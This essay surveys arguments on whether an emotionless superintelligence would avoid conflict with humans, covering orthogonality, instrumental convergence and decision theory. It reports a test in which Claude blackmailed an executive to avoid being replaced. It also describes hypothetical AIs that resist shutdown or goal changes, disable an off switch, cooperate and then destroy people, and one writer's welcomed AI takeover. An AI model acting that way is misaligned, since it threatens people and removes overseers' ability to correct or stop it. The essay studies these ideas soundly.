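# Would a superintelligence without emotions avoid conflict, and would it treat humans as just another animal?

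## The question and the words it depends on

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and strategy. The word usually refers to a machine that does not exist yet, and writers have disagreed for decades about how it would behave towards people. Two common predictions assume it would have no emotions. One is that a mind without anger, fear or pride would find conflict trivial and leave humans alone. The other is that it would see humans as just another animal and give them about as much weight as humans give to cattle or ants.

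The prediction that a superintelligence without emotions would avoid conflict rests partly on everyday psychology. People continue ruinous quarrels because they want revenge or can't accept that they won't recover what they have already lost. A machine without those tendencies might be persuaded not to go to war, according to Gizmodo's *10 Reasons an Artificial Intelligence Wouldn't Turn Evil*.

The comparison with animals is based on how humans have treated other species. Human intelligence has given people so much power that many species now survive only if people choose to preserve them. The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* raises the possibility that AI would treat humans as humans have treated chimpanzees. *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the examples of factory farming and deforestation,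 which animals cannot stop because humans are far more powerful.

The two predictions are compatible. A homeowner who has no quarrel with the ants in the garden, and gives them no thought, would still destroy their nest to build a patio.

### Two meanings of "trivial"

Calling conflict "trivial" for a superintelligence can mean that conflict would be pointless, like arguing over a penny, or that it would be easy to win, like a grandmaster's chess game against a beginner. Only the first meaning gives a reason to expect peace. An easy win would weaken one of the main things that keeps rivals from fighting, which is what they would lose by it.

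Both ideas appear within a few paragraphs of each other in an extract from a 2026 book by the biophysicist Gregory Stock, *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*. Stock first argues that AI would have nothing to fight about. Machines do best in a cold vacuum and badly in the wet, he writes, so they would prefer space, which is practically boundless. The resources humans need are also small beside the energy an advanced civilisation could command. He then argues that if AI did want to be rid of people, it would be "trivial". In his scenario, the AI would wait a century while humans handed over their transport, power, commerce and factories, then switch itself off everywhere at once. Within months, 95% of people would die, and the machines would restart and hunt down the rest.

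Stock does not expect this to happen. He tells the story partly to show how odd the machine's reasons would have to be. But his extract separates how hard a victory would be from how much the machine would gain by it, which the single word combines. Greater intelligence would plausibly make winning easier. It has no obvious effect on the gain, which depends on what the machine is trying to do and whether it could get the same thing elsewhere. If winning takes almost no effort, even a small gain makes it worthwhile. So anyone who expects peace because conflict would be pointless needs a claim about the machine's goals, which does not follow from its intelligence alone.

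### Goals and conflict

A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about, such as getting to work by nine. Behaviour is goal-directed if it adjusts to circumstances to bring about a particular outcome. For example, a commuter who finds the road closed takes the train instead. A ball rolling downhill is not goal-directed, because it simply stops when it meets a wall. Behaviour meets this definition if the means change while the goal stays the same, whether or not emotion is involved.

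Agents pursue final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help achieve something else. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, describes a superintelligence with the final goal of curing cancer. Its makers could not dictate every step, since if they knew the steps they could cure cancer themselves. The machine would have to choose the steps itself, perhaps starting with experiments on how proteins fold. Much of the worry about superintelligence concerns instrumental goals because of a thesis called instrumental convergence. According to this thesis, agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

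Today's AI systems already show simple versions of this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a language model, an AI system trained to predict text. The researchers gave the model a map of a small maze and asked it to reach a target square, one move at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first. It fetched the key and reached the target in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which no longer had a use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

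That second result makes it hard to say exactly what goal the model had. When there was a door, it seemed to collect the key as a means to an end, but when there was no door, it seemed mildly attracted to keys. Arghal and colleagues note that researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. An agent that fails a test may have the goal but lack the ability, and an agent with quite different goals may behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals. Statements about what a superintelligence "would want" are therefore predictions about its behaviour, and nobody can yet check them by examining a machine's internal workings to identify its goals.

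Conflict can also be defined without reference to emotion. *Peace Terms* (Snodderly, 2011), a glossary from the United States Institute of Peace, defines it as two or more individuals or groups pursuing incompatible goals, which includes elections and lawsuits as well as wars. A slightly narrower sense is useful for the question about superintelligence: incompatible aims that at least one side pursues at the other's expense, with or without violence. Two neighbours who both need the last parking space on the street are in conflict once one of them takes it, even if they like each other.

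The phrase "with or without violence" matters because a machine could avoid fighting and still do terrible harm. Stock stresses that the humans in his story die without an epic battle, mostly from losing power, water and food. It would be strange to call that avoiding conflict. The prediction that a superintelligence would be peaceful is reassuring only if it means the machine would not harm humans in pursuing its aims, rather than just that it would not start a war.

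### Feeling, functional emotion and preference

"Emotionless" is the least settled word in the question. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* draws a parallel with "memory", which can refer to an inner experience or a stored record. A person who remembers a birthday party has an experience of remembering it. A laptop that retrieves a photograph of the party also draws on its memory, but hardly anyone supposes that the laptop experiences anything.

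Emotion can be divided in much the same way. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion, such as what it is like to be afraid. A functional emotion is an internal state that changes behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not anything is felt. For example, someone who meets a growling dog feels dread. Their attention also narrows to the dog, their decisions speed up, and their body gets ready to run. An observer could in principle measure these changes without knowing about the dread.

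Researchers disagree about what counts as an emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, use "functional emotions" for patterns they found inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think the term is too strong. In their view, an emotion must involve interpreting a situation in context and then temporarily reorganising how the whole system works, including its attention, speed and motivation. They don't require conscious feeling, a face or a racing heart. They judge that Claude does not meet this standard, but that a group of people under threat can, because the group's attention narrows and its decisions speed up even though no single body contains the fear.

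A machine could therefore have functional emotions without feeling anything. A superintelligence that feels nothing would not necessarily be calm, because a state that works like panic could disrupt its decisions without any experience of panic.

Preference is a less demanding notion than either. Here, having a preference means being disposed to choose one outcome over another. A satellite navigation system has preferences in this sense, because it ranks routes by travel time and picks the quickest, but nobody thinks it feels anything about them. Some writers reject this sense of the word for machines with aims of their own. Slate's *The Philosophical Argument Against Artificial Intelligence Killing Us All* (2016) argues that valuing something requires the ability to feel, and that a machine would have to desire some states of the world and dislike others before it could threaten humanity.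 On that view, an emotionless superintelligence would have no aims that could make it a threat. Ordinary speech doesn't help to settle the matter, because people naturally say that both a nervous chess player and a chess program "want to win".

How developers make language models affects which of these words fit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they start with an immense collection of text and other material, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. For text, it predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections when the prediction is wrong. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of what people write, including how they write when they are angry or afraid. Developers then train the model further to make it useful. They show it examples of the work they want,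 and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on human judgements or on automatic checks of a mathematical answer or a piece of code. To turn the model into an agent, they connect it to tools such as a web browser and a memory, and give it goals, often in plain language. Anthropic's summary (2026) of the research on Claude, published under the same title, adds that modern training pushes models to act like a character with human-like characteristics. A model built from human expression and then rewarded for getting things done is a poor match for the cold machine of popular predictions. Whether a superintelligence would come from the same process is uncertain.

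### Malice and indifference

Malice is wanting someone to come to harm. Indifference is giving that person's welfare no weight. A man who scratches his neighbour's car out of spite is malicious, and a man who blocks the neighbour's drive because he never thought about it is indifferent. The neighbour may be worse off in the second case, for example if the blocked drive delays an ambulance.

A machine without emotions could hardly be malicious in the ordinary sense, but by the same reasoning it could hardly be kind. According to NCC-MITA's *How can AI be dangerous?*, a page on a Maltese government website, most researchers think AI is unlikely to show love or hate, and so see no reason to expect it to become intentionally benevolent or malevolent. The prediction that a superintelligence would avoid conflict depends on its lack of hatred, and the prediction that it would treat humans as just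 another animal on its lack of love. Even the Gizmodo article, which is cheerful about machines throughout, acknowledges that an AI without emotion might have a complete disregard for human life.

The absence of emotion removes one motive for harm and one for restraint. The article *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* on the website If Anyone Builds It notes that as machines took over horses' work, some horses survived because they were still useful, and others because they belonged to people who happened to love horses. An owner without that affection would have had no motive to keep the horses that were no longer useful.

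In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) identifies indifference as the main danger. He observes that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they wish to enslave pigs, and that hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without setting out to do so. He concludes that superintelligent agents without human-like emotions and needs would be a far more serious threat than malevolent ones. His examples do not fully support that conclusion, because the farmers and hunters had the full range of human emotions, including pity, and harmed the animals anyway. Since emotions did not guarantee restraint, it is unclear how much worse a machine without them would be.

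Affection is not the only thing that holds people back. A shopkeeper is polite to a customer he dislikes because he wants the sale. A superintelligence might spare humans because they were useful to it, because fighting them would take too many resources, or because its designers had succeeded in making human welfare part of its final goal. It might also do harm without ill will. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, a machine whose only goal is to eliminate cancer launches the world's nuclear missiles, since a planet with no people has no cancer patients. The example is deliberately crude, but the machine's reasoning involves no hatred. The actions of a machine without love or hate depend on its goals and circumstances, and the disagreement between the two predictions comes down to five disputes.

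- If Slate's article is right that valuing requires feeling, an emotionless machine has no goals to collide with anyone's, whereas if a bare preference is enough, it can have as many as it likes.
- It is also in doubt whether AI systems are emotionless in the first place, at least where functional emotion is concerned.
- Writers in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* and Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* trace the urge to dominate to natural selection, which did not shape AI, and their opponents reply that training could produce similar behaviour by another route.
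- A purely rational agent might be expected to prefer a bargain to a fight, but Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that AI and humans would have unusual trouble judging each other's strength and keeping their promises.
- Animals did not create human beings, as a commenter objects under the Effective Altruism Forum post, and people disagree about how far that and other differences weaken the comparison.

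## The view that a superintelligence without emotions would have no reason to fight

People who expect a superintelligence to be peaceful usually give one of four reasons: it would have no urge to dominate, it would not make the mistakes that lead humans into wars, it could get what it needed elsewhere, or it would be wise enough not to do needless harm. The last reason assumes that intelligence affects what an agent wants, which contradicts the first reason's assumption that it doesn't.

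### The missing motive

Humans want to dominate their rivals because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Intelligence helped those ancestors succeed, but it didn't create that desire. A computer didn't evolve that way, and its designers have no reason to give it the desire. A superintelligence would therefore have no motive to attack people, however capable it was.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to rule the herd. They suggest that people connect intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our primate ancestors. If we had descended from elephants or orangutans, we might see no connection. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative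 groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate is linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence.

The elephants suggest that intelligence can exist without an urge to dominate. But the males fight because they gain something by it, and a machine without their hormones could still end up in a situation where it would gain something by using force.

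Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) adds the example of the panda, a vegetarian that shares a predatory ancestor with carnivorous bears but lost its ferocity without becoming less intelligent. The article also argues that aggression is a sophisticated mental mechanism, so it would not arise in an AI by accident, and predicts that AI will resemble the dog because people will shape it to serve them.

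In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of attaining a goal, and argues that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In humans, reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources, because natural selection is competitive. Pinker thinks people who fear an AI takeover have mistaken a circuit in one primate's brain for the nature of intelligence. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) similarly argues that people's intuitions about intelligence reflect the fact that every intelligence they have known came from biological evolution.

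Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, describes evolved emotions as shortcuts in *When It Comes To AI, Think Protopia, Not Utopia Or Dystopia* (2015). Hunger gets people to eat without working out the calories in a meal, and feeling wronged makes them want revenge without estimating the damage from an unfair deal. In a 2024 Skeptic article, he adds that human brains need shortcuts because they must fit in a skull that can pass through the birth canal. Computers don't need these shortcuts and nobody has built them in, so he thinks it would never occur to a computer to turn on people.

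That conclusion doesn't follow from his account of emotion. If the desire for revenge is a quick substitute for working out whether retaliation is worthwhile, a machine with time to work it out might still retaliate, but only when it expected to gain.

In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), Shermer also relies on the view, found in Slate's article, that wanting requires feeling. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, calls this perhaps the most egregious error in Shermer's case, arguing that a bulldozer with its throttle wedged forward needs no feelings to wreck a city. Torres also cites Olle Häggström, a scholar of existential risk, who asked whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to hit its target.

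Häggström's missile is a better example than the bulldozer because it changes course when its target does, while the bulldozer just keeps going. Pinker would have to agree with Häggström here, because he describes purpose as a system controlling its operations according to the gap between the current state of the world and a goal state. A missile does this without feeling anything. So Pinker's argument that a superintelligence would have no motive to fight can still hold even if Shermer is wrong about wanting.

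Many critics accept that AI would lack human drives. *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers "Probably not." But these critics deny that motives can come only from evolved drives. Another possible source is instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

The most direct reply to Russell comes from the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who had set the problem aside in *The Selfish Machine*, a paper with Simon Friederich. The title of *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry, 2026) refers to the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. In the version of the essay on Human Progress, Boudry argues that Russell's slogan depends on an ambiguity in the word "goal". A living thing has to stay alive to do almost anything its genes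 have shaped it to do, so it has a drive to survive whatever else it is doing. A chess program's goal is confined to one game, or even one move. Chess programs don't resist being switched off when they are about to win, even though being switched off would prevent the win.

Boudry thinks designers should give more capable machines goals with similar limits. Such a machine would pursue its task only while it was running and subject to further instructions, and any resistance to shutdown would cut its reward to zero. He also rejects the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must protect its own existence.

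The chess program doesn't resist being unplugged, but this is weak evidence for the view. The program has no information about its plug and no move that would protect it, so a machine that knows it has an off switch and can act on that knowledge might behave differently. The proposed limits on goals are more promising, but they are advice to designers. They support only the prediction that AI would be peaceful if its makers followed the advice and it worked.

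Boudry discusses a test in which a language model appeared to defend itself. Claude played an email agent at a fictional company whose new technology chief planned to replace it. It found evidence in his inbox that he was having an affair, and threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry thinks the model was continuing a story. The scenario strongly suggested blackmail, and sympathetic colleagues wrote about the shutdown as if a friend were about to be executed. He may be right about the cause, but if the executive had been real, he would have received the same threat. Boudry says such role-play is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to anyone's emails and bank account.

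Boudry also concedes that the picture would change if AI systems competed and reproduced without human supervision. Pinker has offered women as proof that high intelligence need not come with a desire for conquest, but Boudry concedes in a footnote that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let others tamper with their goals. A machine with no wish to rule anyone could likewise fight people who tried to switch it off or change it.

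### The missing errors

A more modest argument is that a machine without emotions would fight less often than people in the same position, because it would not make the mistake of starting or prolonging wars out of temper or wounded pride. Under this argument, wars could still happen when they make sense to the side that starts them.

Gizmodo lists mistakes besides revenge and sunk costs. People defend an argument harder as it weakens, because being wrong about one thing feels like being wrong about everything. They touch wet paint because a sign says not to. Physicians become more confident in their methods the longer they use them, whether or not the methods work. A machine that always compared its predictions with the results might avoid this false confidence.

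The list also includes zero-risk bias. In surveys, people consider two toxic waste sites, one causing eight deaths a year and the other four. They tend to prefer cleaning up the second site completely, which leaves eight deaths a year, to reducing the harm from both so that only six people die. Gizmodo infers that the idea of an AI killing every human reflects a human desire for completeness. A machine at war with humanity would not waste resources on the last small group, and might leave them alone if they kept out of its way.

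This peace would be very limited, since most people could be dead by the time it arrived. The view also assumes the survivors would be harmless. If they could rebuild and strike back, or make a rival machine, the superintelligence might find it worthwhile to hunt them down, as the machines do in Stock's story.

A 2016 post on the economics website Econlib applies the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. The writer expects many governments to create unfriendly AIs on purpose, but finds this no more frightening than the unfriendly governments that already exist. The thought of AI having a greater role in nuclear politics slightly reassures the writer, because human error and passion have played such a large part in it.

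A machine without emotions might still make these errors. A physician's overconfidence may come as much from poor feedback as from pride, and a language model could learn overconfidence from the human writing it is trained on. The argument also assumes that errors cause most wars, but two clear-headed opponents can fail to reach a deal too, for example because neither trusts the other to keep it.

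Some emotions also prevent fights. Shermer's own account in Skeptic includes fear, which makes people pull back from danger. A machine without fear would be cautious only if it estimated the risks accurately. If it overestimated its chances of winning, it would have no fear of losing to restrain it.

### Abundance

Fighting over resources makes sense only if they are worth more than the losses from the fight, and if nothing as good is easier to get. A superintelligence could find energy and matter away from Earth, so it would gain little by fighting humans for theirs. This was part of Stock's case, and the amount of sunlight available supports it. Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth's share to people.

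The Effective Altruism Forum post *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* offers historical support for this view. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The post argues that species and human groups with conflicting goals have often settled into arrangements short of catastrophe, and that humans and AGI are not a special case and can be expected to follow the same pattern.

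But the post describes systems of "mutually-powerful" agents, where each side can presumably hurt the other in a fight, so its lesson may not apply to a superintelligence that could win easily. Such a machine might still avoid fighting while it depended on people. Pinker points out that without human cooperation an AI would be an "impotent brain in a vat", unable to build the faster processors it would run on or the robots that connect it to the world. Gizmodo notes that humans maintain the machines and are spreading them as fast as possible. This dependence would end if people handed over the factories and power stations to machines.

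Critics of the abundance argument mainly deny that resources in space would substitute for resources on Earth. Shermer's article in Skeptic retells their standard example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that exists to make paperclips. It uses up its supplies, then turns the Earth into paperclip factories and moves on to space. Such a machine can make more paperclips by taking both Earth and the rest of the solar system than by taking only one of them.

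Earth is also where the machine would start. In a passage quoted in Skeptic, Bostrom imagines an AI covering the planet's surface with solar panels, reactors and rocket launchers, perhaps within days or weeks, and humans dying because their habitat is gone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about people's bodies, which he says are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

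Much therefore depends on whether the machine's goal has a limit. A machine built to make a thousand paperclips would have little use for most of Earth, let alone a second planet. Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, but a machine whose goal had no limit would still have reason to take that light if doing so required very few resources.

A machine with limited goals, no urge to dominate, no temper and no shortages might still have reasons to fight. If people planned to switch it off, or to build a rival that would work against it, attacking them could serve its goal even though it wanted nothing they owned.

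### Wisdom

The appeal to wisdom is supposed to cover that case too. Its premises are that needless harm is either wrong or self-defeating, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise this, and that it would act accordingly.

Prashant Bhushan, a public interest lawyer who studied philosophy of science, defends a popular version of this view in The Wire. He argues that one sign of true intelligence is knowing that unnecessary harm never helps to achieve a goal and that cooperation is the most effective way to achieve one. In his view, a superintelligence without greed, hate or envy would take its objectives from reason alone, and since the purpose of intelligence is to solve problems, it would want to solve any it came across. It would soon notice war and climate change, and to deal with them it would take away people's weapons, run society more fairly and make human psychology less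 selfish.

Bhushan describes a takeover, which few people would call leaving humans alone. He welcomes it because he thinks humanity is heading for destruction. He also thinks it obvious that the machine would want to preserve itself, and calls the idea of cutting off its power foolish because it would have made backups. Boudry also expects peace, but his hopes depend on an almost opposite machine, one that is indifferent to its own shutdown.

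Bhushan also allows that the superintelligence might do away with humans if it saw that as the only solution to the instability they cause. Otherwise it would want to keep them, because they are perhaps the most complex organisms in the known universe. His argument therefore depends mostly on what counts as "unnecessary" harm. Wisdom would stop the machine from doing harm that served no purpose, but the machine would decide what its purposes required.

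Others argue that harming people would be self-defeating for more practical reasons. The science writer Michael Chorost, quoted in Skeptic, expects AIs to learn morality because they will have to bargain for goods in an economy that humans dominate, and will meet human resistance if they behave badly. Another hope is that an AI would value fairness because cheating would ruin its reputation and lose it chances to trade. If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* describes this hope and rejects it, arguing that AIs probably won't share human desires, even those that are useful in the human brain. A machine might keep its promises only because honesty was useful to it, and it would then have no reason to keep them once humans no longer dominated the economy.

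The more philosophical version doesn't depend on who holds power. Shermer takes it from the philosopher Peter Singer, who compares reasoning to an escalator. People may start to reason for selfish ends, but reasoning "seeks universal application", as Singer puts it in a passage quoted in Skeptic. Someone who claims that his own pain matters will struggle to explain why another person's doesn't. A superintelligence would presumably follow this reasoning further than any human has. The philosopher Steve Petersen also defends this kind of hope, though in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) he treats Bostrom's story of human extinction as worth taking very seriously.

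Pinker relies on a narrower kind of wisdom, the ability to understand what people mean. He describes fears that an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, or that one told to make people happy might put them all on dopamine drips, and calls such stories self-refuting. They require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request, and makers able to design an all-powerful AI but willing to give it control of the universe without testing it. He argues that weighing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, so engineers could hardly forget to include them.

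Critics of all these versions argue that understanding what people want does not imply caring about it. A skilled con artist may understand his victims' hopes and how badly the fraud will hurt them, and use that understanding to rob them. The objection rests on the orthogonality thesis, which in Bostrom's wording is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Pinker's own definition also supports the objection, because if being smart is different from wanting something, a machine could work out exactly what its makers meant without wanting to do it. It is also hard to see why intelligence alone would make a machine kind if it would not make one cruel.

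In Skeptic, Shermer avoids this difficulty by arguing that a machine without feelings would want nothing, and that if a machine developed moral emotions, they would probably include reciprocity and altruism. But Häggström's missile fits neither description because it pursues a target without feeling anything.

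## The view that goals are enough to cause conflict

People who fear a machine without emotions usually argue that a goal can give an agent a reason to take what others need, or to stop others from interfering, and that the agent can act on that reason without anger or ill will.

### Why intelligence does not choose the goal

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debt and go to market. His wish to pay doesn't come from the arithmetic, which only gives him the total. Similarly, reasoning about causes can show that one thing leads to another, but if a person cares about neither, the connection won't affect what they do.

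Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions". He thought it could correct a desire only by showing that the desire rests on a false belief, as when someone stops wanting a fruit on learning that it tastes bad, or that the chosen means won't work. He didn't think reason could show that the desire itself is a mistake, so in his example, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched has not made an error of reasoning.

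Shermer and the Slate article come close to claiming that a machine without passions would do nothing. Hume's view that action requires passion supports this less than it first seems to, because he used "passion" broadly. He included calm desires, such as kindness to children, which disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason and know them mainly by their effects. Such a desire is close to a preference, in the sense of a disposition to choose. Still, Hume was writing about human minds and tied desire to the prospect of pleasure or pain, and evidence from brain injuries also bears on whether people can decide well without feeling. The part of his argument that applies most easily to machines is the distinction between working out how to get something and wanting it.

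*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) bases the orthogonality thesis on a similar separation. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

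Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His argument doesn't depend on Hume being right that beliefs can't motivate action without a desire. Even if some can, a machine could be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or could have other desires strong enough to override them. The thesis is about which machines could exist, not how likely people are to build them.

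He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to distinguish intelligence from good sense. A man cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why a superintelligence might keep a petty goal even after considering alternatives. He imagines a machine that exists to make paperclips and has begun to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges both options by how many paperclips they would produce. Switching to ecosystems would mean fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps its current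 goal. People's low opinion of paperclips matters to it only if that opinion affects paperclip production.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström replied that if it did, making paperclips had never been its final goal. Its real goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim.

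The philosophers Müller and Cannon, to whom Häggström is replying, object that a superintelligence would by definition be better than humans at ethics as well as engineering. Häggström agrees that it could reason about ethics, but thinks a machine that wanted only to win at the board game Go would have no reason to act on its conclusions. He accepts that his argument mostly fails if three conditions hold: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them compels an agent to obey. He doubts that all three hold but does not rule it out. Even then, people would be safe only if the moral truths favoured keeping them alive. Häggström also admits that his answer to Lindenfors is slightly circular, because it assumes that final goals can be stable.

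An agent can also have ordinary reasons to change its goal. In another of Häggström's examples, a stronger machine captures the paperclip maker. It offers a mountain of paperclips if the paperclip maker will adopt conservation as its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The paperclip maker accepts because doing so produces more paperclips. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a machine so poor that it takes a marketer's money in return for wanting to promote the marketer's products.

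*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and others, raises a more basic objection, that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals. Someone who gives up the goal of running a marathon hasn't failed to do what one of their goals requires, because running it is no longer their goal. If this is right, a perfectly rational machine might let people change its goal. But a reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers may build machines that judge the whole future by the values the machines have now, since people are roughly like that and current AI systems seem to be a bit like it too. Such a machine would resist having its goal changed, whether or not rationality required it to.

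### Choosing without anger

Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent would choose, provides a simple rule for turning goals into actions. The agent considers each action it could take and the outcomes that might follow. It multiplies the value of each outcome by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the action a with the highest total:

Σ P(o|a) × U(o), added up over all outcomes o

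P(o|a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. U(o) is the outcome's utility, a number for how much the agent prefers it. The rule has no term for anger, fear or pride, so anger could affect the result only by changing one of these two numbers. For instance, an angry man may overestimate his chance of winning or value his opponent's pain.

Suppose an agent wants a resource worth 100 units, and the other side offers it 60 units for certain. It could instead try to seize all 100, with a 90% chance of success and nothing if it fails. Seizing is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 units on average, minus whatever the attempt would use up. If the attempt would use up 5 units, the agent expects to gain 85, which is more than 60, so it seizes the resource. If the attempt would use up 45 units, the agent expects to gain only 45, so it accepts the offer. The agent is equally calm in both cases,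 and its choice depends on whether the attempt would use up more or less than 30 units.

Emotions could change either decision. Suppose again that the attempt uses up 45 units, but that the agent is angry and values hurting the other side at 20 units. Seizing is now worth 65, so it attacks when a calm agent would have settled. People have this kind of war in mind when they say that a machine without a temper would fight less. Now suppose that the attempt uses up 5 units and that the agent cares about the other side, so it counts harming them as a loss of 30. Seizing is then worth 55, so it accepts the offer. An agent with neither anger nor concern would settle in the first case and attack in the second.

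The example leaves out a lot, including the possibility that an opponent who expected an attack would offer more than 60. But it shows that an agent's behaviour can change completely while its goal and temperament stay the same. Bostrom describes a machine that values only calculating the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as that led to more digits, and destroy them as soon as it expected to calculate more by doing so. In the worked example, this would happen if the machine became so powerful that the cost of seizing fell from 45 to 5. Years of cooperation would be poor evidence of how the machine would behave after that change.

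In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argues that agents who break this rule can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money travelling in circles. So a machine that could examine and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws before anyone exploited them.

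Bostrom is more cautious. Fixing every inconsistency takes effort, so an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may reasonably leave some alone. The rule is therefore an idealisation that a real machine might follow only roughly. That would still be enough for the example, since a burglar doesn't need to calculate an exact expected value to see that an empty house with an open window is a good target.

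### How different goals lead to the same means

Instrumental convergence is supposed to make it possible to predict what a superintelligence would fight over, even if its goals could be almost anything. Omohundro explained the idea to AI researchers with a seemingly harmless example, a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

If someone turns the robot off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to resist anyone changing its goal to include checkers, because it would then play less chess. It has a reason to improve its own algorithms, because better ones would improve every later game. It would also benefit from more computers, energy and time, and its goal gives it no reason to care who loses them. Omohundro warned that without very careful design, the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

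None of these steps depends on chess. A robot that wanted to prove theorems or plant trees would also get less done if someone switched it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the point about being turned off and explain it to friends, while some adults in his audiences stood up, red in the face, to object.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people feel no drive to fill in their tax returns. They do it because not doing it would cause trouble and get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could seek energy or stop people from switching it off for the same kind of reason.

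Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy* describes an AI that steers a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI keeps the robot out of the way of trucks because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. A survival instinct helps keep humans alive while they are busy with other things, but the AI has to avoid destruction some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger comes from staying intact and getting resources, whatever the motive. They compare this with a chess program that beats a human player without feeling competitive.

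The comparison is fair about feelings, but beating someone at chess is very different from stopping them from unplugging the machine. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a point similar to Boudry's. It argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves and positions its designers gave it to search, however much computing power it has.

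The objection applies less well to the coffee robot, which has to deal with trucks, pedestrians and whatever else it meets on the way. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* credits Stuart Russell with a version of the story in which the robot disables its own off switch so that nothing can interfere with fetching the coffee. A robot that can recognise a truck as an obstacle might also be able to recognise a person reaching for the switch as one. Whether it would do so depends on how its designers define the task and what else they train it to care about.

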